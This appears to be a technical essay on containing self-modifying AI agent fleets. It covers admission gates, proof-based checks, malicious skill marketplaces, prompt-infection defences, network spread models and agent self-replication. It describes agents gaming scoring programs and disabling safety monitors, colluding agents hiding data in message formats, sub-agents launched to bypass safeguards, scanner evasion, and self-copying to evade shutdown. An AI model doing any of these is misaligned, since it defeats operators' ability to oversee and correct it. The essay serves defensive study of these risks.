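1. A "meta agent", whose job is to improve the system, studies recent runs and proposes one limited edit. It has to give its evidence, the cause of the problem and the improvements it predicts.
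2. The kernel confirms that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
3. The kernel runs the old and new versions on two sets of programming tasks, one of them held out.
4. It rejects the edit if either score drops by more than 0.03 or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
5. It sets aside any edit that gains more than 0.3 for a person to review, since such a large jump is suspicious.
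6. It activates an edit that passes, and keeps the old version so that the operator can restore it.

Only one set of changes that the system wrote for itself went through this gate: four lessons from earlier runs, such as trying a restricted search for about a minute before committing a large budget to it. The new version scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old one, and both scored 1.000 on the other. But the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run ($5.50 compared with $2.72), so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan concludes that the gate worked as designed and that there is no evidence yet of the system improving itself. The result is also little evidence of how well the gate would stop a dangerous change, since this one was harmless and was rejected for its cost.

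The quick-release skill would probably pass. Agents are allowed to edit skills, so the check on file locations would not stop it. It would make the agent faster and perhaps cheaper. The gate's five tasks cover reading a data file, planning a route, colouring a graph, merging intervals and packing bins, and none needs a security scan. To catch the skill, the operator would have to add a task in which the agent releases software with a known flaw, and check that the scan still runs.

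A gate that compares each version only with the one before can also allow gradual decline. If each new version may cost 1.5 times as much as the last, five edits could raise the cost to 7.6 times the original (1.5⁵). Safety scores can worsen gradually in the same way, so the gate should also compare each new version with a fixed reference.

### Requiring a proof

The strictest gate would demand a proof for every change, as in the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which gives a number for how good an outcome is. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that

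expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing with the current program.

The current program would keep searching for better rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of waiting. A proof therefore means that, if the axioms are correct, the machine should make this change now rather than wait for a better one.

Requiring a proof of this kind would stop an agent from adopting a change that scored well on a test only by luck, but it would not correct a badly chosen utility function. If utility depended only on how fast the agent released software, the machine might correctly prove that it should skip the scan. The axioms would also have to describe the agent's environment accurately, and nobody can come close to doing that for a language model working in a large company's code. Even with perfect axioms, the machine could miss real improvements, because Gödel's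 incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof.

Proof runs into a different difficulty when a system wants to replace the part of itself that checks proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that agent A takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. A wants to hand over to agent B, which follows the same rule and also uses T. A cannot foresee every action that B will take, so it needs a general argument:

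1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that B takes will be safe.

T cannot prove the second step in general, even though it looks obvious. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. It implies that T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if T can prove that the action is safe. To prove the second step for every possible action, T would therefore have to prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. So A cannot use this argument to approve B, even though B is exactly as careful as A.

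A could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, but each generation could then prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several partial ways around the obstacle. The obstacle matters less for an agent under a fixed gate, because B's later changes go to the same checker as A's did, and the operator has their own reasons for relying on it. The Infinity Machine's meta agent, for example, may rewrite its method of proposing edits but not the gate that accepts them.

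Operators can still use proof for narrow claims. For example, an analysis tool can prove that a sufficiently simple script never writes outside its own folder. Operators still need tests or human review to decide whether the script is a good idea.

### Requiring tests

Tests are practical, but an agent can learn to pass them without getting better. The Infinity Machine's research agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round. In one task, they had to build a model that could add ten-digit numbers with as few weights as possible. They went from five weights to one by writing the other four into the code as constants. In an astronomy task, an agent noted that some kinds of event earned unlimited credit, then submitted 240 supposed single events and 39 supposed pairs.

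These agents were solving outside problems rather than editing themselves, but the same kind of shortcut would work on an admission gate. Ganesan found that hidden test data combined with trial runs on examples known to be good or bad protected the results better than instructions did. An operator can similarly test the gate by submitting changes known to be harmful and counting how many it accepts.

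Keeping the tests hidden is less effective if an agent may try repeatedly. If each version of a harmful change has a 5% chance of passing the tests, independently of the others, an agent that submits 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰). Limiting resubmissions reduces this risk with little effect on honest proposals.

Tests are weaker still when agents write them. In the Infinity Machine, an agent can request a new tool, and a second agent writes both the tool and its tests. The kernel reruns those tests before anyone may use the tool. The rerun confirms that the tool passes, but the tests may not cover what matters most.

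The system can also run without a person approving the scoring program. One agent writes the program, and the kernel tries it on cases with known answers. Another agent then looks for invalid solutions that the program would accept, and a further agent later checks the final result without seeing the program. In one run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known method used 180. The agent that wrote the task accidentally reversed the scale:

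| Comparisons in the method | Score the system gave |
|---|---|
| 186 | 1.000 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (would have been a new record) | 0.364 |

The adversarial agent wrote 23 files to fool the program, and the program rejected them all. The checks still missed the error because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, but not whether it ranked them correctly. The mistake did no harm because no agent found a method with 179 comparisons. Nobody was cheating, and Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task. But a gate with a reversed safety score would favour the most dangerous changes.

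### Requiring a person's approval

A person may notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. The difficulty is the number of changes. Suppose that each of the 99 agents proposes three lasting changes a day, and that a careful review takes ten minutes:

99 × 3 × 10 = 2,970 minutes, or 49.5 hours a day.

If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the operator needs nine reviewers. A single reviewer handling all 297 daily proposals would have about 73 seconds for each. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, that reviewer has to find about three a day, and nearly all the proposals look reasonable.

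The operator could use tests to sort the changes first. Suppose the tests reject 99 and the gate automatically admits 168 that seem low-risk, such as notes that expire after two days. That leaves 30 for review, which takes five hours. But if the gate wrongly classifies one of the three harmful changes as low-risk, the reviewer never sees it.

The Infinity Machine's threshold for human review shows how this kind of sorting can fail. The kernel refers a change to a person only if it raises the score by more than 0.3, but the old version already scored 0.927 and 1.000 on the two sets of tasks. If scores cannot exceed 1, as in the system's research tasks, no change could gain nearly that much, so the kernel would never refer one. A better rule for this purpose would select changes by what they affect, such as any edit to a security scan, a permission or a log.

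Chen and colleagues observe that users of coding agents often grant full write access to avoid approving each change. NemoClaw prompts its operator to approve each network address that is not yet on the permitted list. An approved address stays permitted until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox, so a hurried approval can have a lasting effect.

Reviewers can save effort by reading the agents' own notes, but only while the agents are candid. In two of the four cases where agents exploited a scoring program, they openly described what they were doing, once under the heading of review risk.

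Operators may also be able to group similar proposals. Agents running on the same model often find the same shortcut, so one review could settle dozens of requests. But a mistaken approval would then reach dozens of agents at once.

### Staged release and rollback

A bad change will sometimes pass the gate, so the operator can release each change to a few agents first. In the fleet, a new skill might go to 3 agents for one day, then to 15 for two days, and then to everyone. The first two stages give 33 agent-days (3 × 1 + 15 × 2). If the skill causes a visible problem on 5% of agent-days, the chance of seeing at least one before the full release is 82% (1 − 0.95³³). If it causes one on 0.1% of agent-days, the chance is only about 3%.

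The operator would need about 3,000 agent-days, roughly a month for the whole fleet, to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer problem. Staged release is therefore good at catching frequent faults but poor at catching rare ones. It can also miss behaviour that appears late, as with the customer-service agent that changed suddenly after 50 stable rounds.

What the operator monitors may matter more than how long each stage lasts. The quick-release skill might not cause a visible problem for months, until an unscanned flaw reaches customers. If the operator counts releases that lack a scan report, the operator will see the fault the first time the skill is used.

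Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a change turns out to be harmful. The Infinity Machine keeps every generation of its genome in an archive that the agents cannot write to. A fleet operator needs the same kind of archive for instruction files, skills and memory, and should restore all three together. Tallam's experiment showed that much of an agent's changed behaviour can remain if the operator restores only the instruction file.

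If the fleet adopts the skill on Monday and the operator discovers the problem on Thursday, restoring everything to Monday's version also deletes three days of useful notes. Each entry in The Infinity Machine's playbook lists the runs that support it, so an operator could instead remove only the entries that depend on runs affected by a bad change. This works only if the agent recorded its evidence accurately and did not draw on the same runs elsewhere.

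Rollback changes the agents but not the world. The operator would still have to scan everything the fleet released between Monday and Thursday.

### Writing a new agent instead

A common objection is that restricting self-modification is pointless, because an agent that can write code can write a new agent without the restrictions and leave its own files unchanged. The new agent could be a script of a few dozen lines that sends text to a model, runs the commands in the reply and repeats.

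The objection holds for any limit that covers only those files. In the fleet, an agent could leave its locked instruction file alone and write a script that calls the same model with different instructions, including one to skip the scan. But a working agent also needs a process to run in, a model to call, and access to the systems it acts on. The operator can control all of these, so the limit on self-modification has to cover launching processes and getting access to a model.

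The operator should attach process restrictions to the sandbox and not just to the agent's program, so that they also apply to any process the agent launches. NemoClaw does this for many of its controls. For example, a process that the agent starts cannot gain extra system privileges. NemoClaw also limits the agent to 512 processes and removes compilers from the sandbox, but neither measure would stop the agent from launching another agent, which needs only one process and can run as an uncompiled script.

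A new agent inside the sandbox would face the same file and network restrictions as the old one, but it would lack any safeguard built into the old agent's program, such as its instruction file or a monitor that reads its reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to Reuters. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes further cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. An operator who wants to let agents start helpers can require them to use a launcher outside the sandbox, which attaches the approved instructions and monitor every time.

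Controlling model access is probably the best way to block an unapproved agent, because without a model the script is only an ordinary program. NemoClaw sends approved model requests through a controlled route and keeps the provider's key away from the agent. NVIDIA advises operators not to add other model providers to the list of permitted addresses, because an agent could then use a stolen key.

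Several of NemoClaw's optional settings would weaken this protection. One lets a separately installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contact Anthropic with its own credentials. Another lets the agent download any model from Hugging Face, and the agent might then run that model inside the sandbox if the machine is powerful enough. A third, meant for personal use, lets every program reach almost any internet address through the standard web ports. Each has legitimate uses, but an operator who turns one on may give the agent a way to obtain an unrestricted model.

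A new agent might also use the old agent's approved route. NemoClaw can restrict a route to particular programs, but if one of these is a script interpreter, it might run the new agent's script too. The software that forwards model requests could hash the system prompt in each request and reject any request whose hash isn't approved. That would block the simplest version of this, but a new agent could keep the approved system prompt and put its own instructions after it.

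Coding agents have to launch processes to test software, so operators cannot forbid it entirely. An agent may also be able to launch processes outside its sandbox. If it can change a repository whose build system runs new code automatically, any script it adds to that code will run on the build machine, where the sandbox's restrictions do not apply. The operator has to restrict that machine as well.

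### What the limits cost

Locking installed skills appears to interfere very little with harmless ones. Before testing their lock, Chen and colleagues ran 300 harmless skills and compared the hash of each skill's code before and after. Only one skill's code had changed, because the agent had fixed a file path that the skill's author had written incorrectly. With the lock in place, the agent could not make this fix but completed the task just as well, and the other 299 skills also completed their tasks.

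The researchers also searched the documentation of 15,067 skills for instructions to modify code. An automatic filter found 133 candidates, which they read by hand. Only 11 skills, or 0.07%, required a change. Eight asked for settings such as a password or an output folder, which the user could supply in other ways. The other three included a folder that the author intended users to edit. None required a change to what the code did.

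These figures may be slightly too low. The 300 trials used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a more capable agent might repair faulty scripts more often. With one case in 300, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%. The filter would also have missed documentation with unusually worded instructions to make changes. Even so, an operator could lock installed skills and make exceptions for the few that need them.

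The results do not apply to agents built to improve themselves by changing their own code. A complete lock would have prevented all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. Saving skills also helped most of the agents in the tests that led to SafeEvolve. For such systems, the drawbacks of a gate include the useful changes it rejects as well as the resources needed to run it.

Ganesan's gate took 57 minutes and cost $8.22 to assess one candidate. At that rate, assessing the fleet's 297 daily proposals would cost about $2,400 a day and keep twelve copies of the gate running around the clock. The cost would depend on the model and the tests, but checking every change from every agent would be expensive.

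An operator could avoid most of this by letting only one development agent propose changes, in a closed test environment, and giving the other 98 agents read-only copies of whatever the gate approves. At three proposals a day, the gate would cost about $25 and a careful human review would take half an hour. The fleet would learn more slowly, because it would no longer benefit directly from what the other agents discovered in their work. The operator could recover some of that learning by letting them send the development agent suggestions as plain reports, though these reports would be another channel between agents.

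## Restricting what agents may pass to one another

Any of the 98 agents could mislead the one development agent that reads their reports, and the next approved skill from that agent would spread the mistake to the whole fleet. An operator could prevent this by stopping agents from sending anything. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried this on one of three agent frameworks they had attacked with self-copying text. When they switched off messaging, the text stayed in the first agent's files but reached no other agent. When they switched off file-writing instead, the text spread but did not last. Switching off both stopped the attack but also stopped the agents from doing their normal work.

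Operators who want their agents to cooperate therefore have to filter what the agents pass to one another. Skills and messages need different filters, because a recipient is supposed to follow a skill but may only need to read a message.

### Author and signature

In early 2026, an account called hightower6eu published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious software, found 28 versions of one of them, an "auto-updater". Several checks could have stopped such a skill before an agent installed it.

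The registry could have verified the identity of each skill's author. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and no marketplace tied accounts to verified identities. By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

A verified identity gives the registry someone to hold responsible and lets it act on everything that person has published. This would have helped on ClawHub, where two accounts had published 88% of the 627 malicious skills that *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed in an April snapshot. But a verified identity does not show whether a particular skill is safe. In the fleet of 99, an agent that has learned to skip the security scan would publish its quick-release skill under its real name.

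A signature adds proof that the holder of a certain key approved the skill's exact contents. ClawHub began without signatures, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. Signatures would not have made the auto-updater safe, since an attacker can sign a malicious skill with their own key.

A signature covers only the files in the skill's folder. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 relied on a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent supposedly had to install before the skill would work. OpenSourceMalware traced 341 of 353 payloads in one wave of attacks to the same download on GitHub. The owner of such a download can replace it at any time without changing the signed skill. An operator can close this gap by accepting only skills that contain everything they run or that list a hash for each download.

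The 607 cases are less varied than they appear, because many of the skills are duplicates. Only 193 skills remained after *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from the same 703.

### Scanning

ClawHub added automatic scanning after the first attacks became public in February. Yang and colleagues tested four scanners that public registries use and two others. The best of the registries' scanners, skill-scanner running on the model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Skill-vetter, one of the two that registries do not use, missed 7.0% of malicious skills but flagged only 6.3% of harmless ones.

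Those rates have different implications in a library where malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the proportion in the April snapshot.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 95 | 5 | 1,762 | 5% |
| skill-vetter | 93 | 7 | 624 | 13% |

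At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 310 hours to review skill-scanner's alerts and 120 hours to review skill-vetter's. An operator who blocks every flagged skill avoids this work but loses many useful skills.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of scanner. Yang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On one set of real skills, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

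Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged a sensitive step, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. Some scanners also detected an attack but then classified it as harmless in a later review. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address such errors, its average score rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had covered. Two reviewers then judged a sample from a pool of 276 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought a person should examine. The reviewers also thought a person should examine about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. This category is broader than malicious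 skills, so these results do not contradict Yang and colleagues' much lower miss rates.

Feedback from other users provides little extra protection. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings in June had neither a star nor a comment, and the registry had nearly doubled in 91 days.

A more selective approach is to trace what a skill does with data. The scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* translates a skill's text and code into a common form, then looks for dangerous data paths, such as one from a private file to an outside server. It flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills in the April snapshot. After running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand, the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, so about one alert in four was correct. They did not check all the skills the scanner passed, so the number of malicious skills it missed is largely unknown.

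Attackers also adapt to scanners. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's scans had failed to block between February and May 2026. One contained a file that the attacker had made too large for the scanners to process. A library can prevent this trick by refusing anything its scanner cannot read in full.

### Quarantine and limited permissions

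A library can quarantine a new skill and run it in isolation before agents can install it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on two other public registries. An initial scan narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran each of these in a sealed environment with fake passwords and watched for suspicious behaviour, such as sending the passwords to an outside address. These tests flagged 762 skills, and the researchers confirmed 157 of them as malicious.

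A trial run provides evidence of what a skill does only under the conditions of the trial, so a clean run is weak evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues limited each run to 60 seconds. When they reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, 93% contained triggers that had not fired in that time, though a dormant trigger does not prove that a skill is malicious.

Delaying the release of new skills can help even without a better way to test them. The hightower6eu account published one group of skills on January 31 and February 2, and Koi Security exposed the campaign on February 1. If ClawHub had given researchers a week to inspect new skills before agents could install them, the warning would have come before anyone could use that group. The rule would also delay every useful skill, and it would work only if someone inspected the skills during that week.

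If a bad skill passes all these checks, the operator can still reduce the damage by running it without the agent's full permissions. One of the skills Liu and colleagues found, math-calculator, contained hidden code that gave an attacker control of the user's machine over the internet. A calculator does not need internet access, and if the scaffold had run the script without that access, the hidden code could not have connected to the attacker.

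Permissions are harder to limit when the harm comes from a skill's instructions. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md files, not in scripts. An agent follows these instructions using its own tools, and when several skills are loaded, the scaffold cannot reliably trace an action to one of them. The operator therefore has to restrict the whole session, for example by starting a helper agent with only one skill and the files it needs.

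Limited permissions would not stop the quick-release skill, because it needs permission to release software and does its harm by using that permission. The operator would have to make the release system reject any software without a scan report.

### Recall

Early counts of malicious skills on ClawHub rose quickly as researchers kept looking. SC Media reported that Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) notes that Koi later raised its count to 824. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the security response team Antiy CERT, counted at least 1,184 and found that ClawHub's first large removal had missed some.

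The available dates show only roughly how long removal took. Hightower6eu's skills were in the April 20 snapshot, eleven weeks after Koi exposed the campaign, and were gone from the public registry by July 15. Some could have disappeared much earlier, because the snapshot may have included skills that ClawHub had already withdrawn. Of the 627 malicious skills in the snapshot, 23 were still identifiable in July, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

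ClawHub deleted the five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts behind them, and the other two registries removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenClaw also gave users a way to report skills. All these removals depended on someone noticing the skill first.

Removing a listing stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills. To recall a skill, an operator needs a record of which agents installed which version, and a block list that the scaffold checks whenever it loads a skill. If the scaffold checks the list only when a session starts, and sessions last up to eight hours, an agent could keep using the skill for up to eight hours after the recall.

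A block list based on hashes would need a separate entry for each of the auto-updater's 28 versions. It would also miss later copies, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts. The operator therefore has to search for similar skills as well as identical ones, including any that agents wrote after reading the original. Recalling a skill does not recover stolen passwords, so the operator also has to replace them.

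### Fixed formats for messages

A filter can be stricter for messages than for skills, because many messages need to convey only a few facts. A coding agent reporting on a test could choose one of four results, one of four levels of urgency and one of 1,000 known files. The message would have no free-text field where the agent could write an instruction to skip the scan.

This protects a recipient that would otherwise obey a bad message by mistake. It is weaker against two agents that collude, because they can agree on a code. The format above allows 16,000 possible messages, so each one can carry about 14 bits, and two agents could send a 1,000-character script in about 570 messages. The agents in the Hugging Face incident similarly wrote messages in folder names. The operator can make sending a script this way impractical by limiting how many reports an agent may send, but useful reports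 can always carry some hidden information.

### Labels that show where a message came from

When agents need free text, the operator can label each message with its source. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early test of this idea. Lee and Tiwari hid instructions in an email, PDF or web page that the first agent in a chain would read. The instructions were for each agent to abandon its task, carry out part of an attack and repeat the instructions to the next agent. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when they saw all of it.

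Their defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the recipient can distinguish it from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The researchers also tried Marking, which inserts a symbol into text from other agents. Marking stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after the researchers put underscores between the words of the attack. Tagging and Marking together stopped all the attacks they tested, while Tagging combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request let 3% through.

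Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might defeat the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, supports this warning. They adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including the family of methods that Marking comes from, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A label is also unreliable if a model assigns it. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of agents whose memory system used a model to rate each memory's importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the attack text an average rating of 1.94. When the researchers added a sentence asking for the highest rating, the average rose to 10, and the attack spread through the town instead of dying out within a few turns. The software that delivers a message should therefore label it according to its source.

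### Enforcing the labels

Even a correct label does not help if the model ignores it, so information-flow tracking uses separate software to enforce the labels. Everything a program or model produces gets the lowest trust level among its inputs, and the software blocks a privileged action, such as releasing code, if untrusted information could have caused it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this by splitting the agent in two. Suppose that a person asks it to read a test report and release version 4.2 if the tests passed:

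1. A privileged model, which sees only the person's request, writes a short program to fetch the report, extract the result and release the software if the result is a pass.
2. A quarantined model reads the report and extracts the result. It cannot use any tools.
3. A separate interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policy.

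An instruction in the report to skip the scan has no effect, because the model that writes the program never reads it. The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on everyday tasks such as email and banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so part of the loss of usefulness was due to engineering.

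The guarantee restricts the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that its information is true. A false report that the tests passed could still lead CaMeL to release faulty software, unless the policy requires the result to come from a trusted source. CaMeL also has trouble when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email, because the privileged model cannot plan steps it is not allowed to read.

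*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. A single model plans one step at a time, but FIDES stores untrusted results outside the model's context and gives it only a name for each. The model can send an isolated model a narrow question about a stored result, such as one with a yes or no answer. It can also open the result, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any action for which the policy requires a trusted context. An agent that opens an untrusted file early may therefore be unable to finish its task.

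Neither system solves the problem of shared skills, because a skill is useful only if it can change the agent's plan. The agent cannot follow a skill that the operator labels untrusted, but once the operator labels it trusted, the tracking no longer protects against it. Approving a skill means changing its label, so the protection is only as good as the checks done before approval.

### A defence against self-copying text

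CaMeL and FIDES mainly protect an agent during a task. Zha and Wang designed the RTW-A defence for text that an agent saves and rereads later. They had found 31 places in the three frameworks where an agent could write text that would later enter its model's context. In 26 of these, the text entered as part of a user's request. Attacks worked better this way than through the system prompt, although the researchers give no rates. Locking the instruction file would leave most of the 31 places open.

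Under RTW-A, only a signed update from an administrator can change instruction files. New memories go into a separate store and enter trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format that has no room for instructions or permissions. Other files stay writable, but an agent with powerful permissions cannot read a file that untrusted text may have influenced. An agent that reads outside messages loses permission for high-risk actions, such as sending messages or changing shared files, until its context is cleared or something outside the model approves the content.

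Zha and Wang prove that, under this system, an attacker's text cannot be saved, read again and then cause a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, never loses track of a label, and refuses high-risk actions after an agent reads untrusted text. But the design lets a person approve these actions, so the guarantee would not hold if someone approved a bad message.

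The defence blocked every attack that the researchers tried, but they tested it on only one framework. They say it did not disrupt legitimate work, but report no figures for completed tasks or added delay. The disruption could be considerable in a coding team, where agents constantly read one another's messages, because an agent that had read one untrusted message could not reply without approval. Cohen's limit on how far information may be shared had the same problem.

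### How the shape of the network affects spread

All these filters reduce the chance that a bad item passes along a particular link. The operator can also reduce the number of links. *Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2003) gives a standard model for how much this helps. An affected agent passes a behaviour along each of its links at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ. The behaviour dies out if

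β/δ < 1/λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact network. To calculate it, the operator makes a table with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. λ is roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each extra step. (Wu and colleagues used the same letter for a rate of transmission.)

If each of the 99 agents has four links, the number of routes grows fourfold at each step, so λ is 4 and the threshold is 0.25. Now suppose that the operator adds a library linked to all of them. Let *a* be the eigenvector's value for each agent and *b* its value for the library. The definition of an eigenvalue requires that multiplying a value by λ gives the sum of its neighbours' values:

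λa = 4a + b

λb = 99a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives λ² − 4λ − 99 = 0. The positive solution is 2 + √103, or about 12.1, so the threshold falls to about 0.08. A behaviour with a ratio of 0.1 would die out without the library but could spread with it.

| Network of 99 agents | λ | Threshold for β/δ |
|---|---|---|
| Four links each, no library | 4 | 0.25 |
| Four links each within nine groups of 11, with one library per group | 5.9 | 0.17 |
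| Four links each, with one library for everyone | 12.1 | 0.08 |
| Every agent linked directly to every other | 98 | 0.01 |

The earlier estimate that *p* must stay below about 1% corresponds to the last row, because it was based on treating a shared library as direct contact between every pair of agents. Here, a behaviour has to enter the library before it can reach another agent.

The model assumes that links work equally well in both directions, that each transmission is independent of the others, and that agents can catch the same behaviour again after they recover. It also treats the library as another agent with the same rates. The behaviour should disappear quickly below the threshold and may persist above it.

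A real library has its own rates, and the operator controls some of them. Let *r* be the rate of transmission between linked agents, *u* the rate at which an affected agent gets the behaviour into the library, *d* the rate at which an agent picks it up from there, and *s* the rate at which the operator removes it from the library, all relative to the rate at which agents recover. If *r* is below 0.25, the behaviour dies out when

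99 × u × d < s × (1 − 4r).

With *r*, *u* and *d* at 0.1 and *s* at 1, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.6, so the behaviour can spread. If a scanner blocks half of the bad uploads, the left side falls to 0.495 and the behaviour dies out. Removing bad skills twice as fast also works, because the right side rises to 1.2. But if the operator never removes anything, *s* is zero and the containment condition cannot hold unless the scanner blocks every bad upload.

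### Getting useful skills and fixes through

Splitting the fleet into nine groups doubles the threshold compared with a single library, but it also slows the spread of useful skills. A skill an agent discovers reaches only the ten others in its group until someone approves it for the rest of the fleet. Without any library, an agent with four links can reach at most 52 others in three steps, so a useful skill would need at least four steps to reach all 98 others. With a shared library, it needs two steps, one into the library and one out.

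This delay is especially harmful for security fixes. If the operator discovers that the quick-release skill skips the scan, any group that has not yet received the fix may keep releasing unsafe software. The operator can avoid the delay by sending fixes through a separate channel that agents can read but not write to. The scaffold would accept only fixes with the operator's valid signature. This channel does not change λ in the network model, because agents cannot pass a behaviour into it.

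An attacker might take over the channel itself. In 2020, attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in its signed updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update. An attacker who controlled the fleet's channel could likewise reach all 99 agents in one step, and every agent would treat the attacker's instructions as trusted.

The operator can require two people to sign each fix with keys stored on different machines, though this does not help if both miss a backdoor in it. Sending each fix to a few agents first gives the operator a chance to notice a backdoor, but leaves the other agents exposed for longer to the flaw it repairs.

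It may be better to limit what an urgent fix can do. The fast channel could be used only to disable a skill or restore a version the operator had already approved, while new code would still go through the usual gate. An attacker who gained control of the channel could disrupt the fleet's work but could not install new code. The operator would also have to prevent the channel from restoring versions with known flaws or disabling safeguards such as the security scan.

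## Copying onto machines the operator does not run

The operator of the 99 agents can lock folders, recall skills and restore old versions because it runs the machines. Suppose one agent copies its instruction file, memory and skills to a rented server and starts a second agent there. The skills were read-only in the fleet, but each computer's operating system enforces that setting, so whoever administers the rented server can make the copied skills writable. The second agent would check the operator's signatures and block list only if the first agent had included those checks when installing it.

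The operator still has some control over the copy's links to the fleet. For example, the operator could shut the copy out of the company's code by replacing the fleet's passwords. But to prevent such a copy from running at all, the operator has to limit what leaves the fleet, and the owners of other machines have to make those machines harder to take over.

### What an agent might copy

A copy that has its own weights is the most independent, because nobody outside the machine it runs on can switch it off. It is also the hardest to make, because the files are large and the machine needs a lot of memory and usually graphics processors (GPUs). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model whose weights take up about 119 GB.

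An agent can avoid moving weights by copying only its scaffold, which then sends requests to the same model at the company that hosts it. The copy needs an account with that company, and TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's warning that such agents might steal people's credentials to get one. If someone notices the theft, the company can close the stolen account and stop every copy that uses it.

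An agent might also give its instructions to a different model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that about 50 KB of text files define an OpenClaw agent, and that an agent could copy these files elsewhere and start the copy running. This resembles infection by message, except that the agent starts a new agent instead of persuading an existing one. How much of the original behaviour survives depends on the new model. In the mind virus experiments, some models rejected instructions that others adopted.

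### Installing a copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made an early claim that AI systems could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B had copied themselves, and that they could do so to avoid being shut down. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

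In the 2025 tests, the researchers gave the agents access to the place where the copy would run, but they had to plan the copying, carry it out and fix any errors themselves. According to Air and colleagues, an agent on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time under these conditions. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?* objects that the first Fudan test did not technically meet the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, though it accepts that the system copied both its weights and its scaffold.

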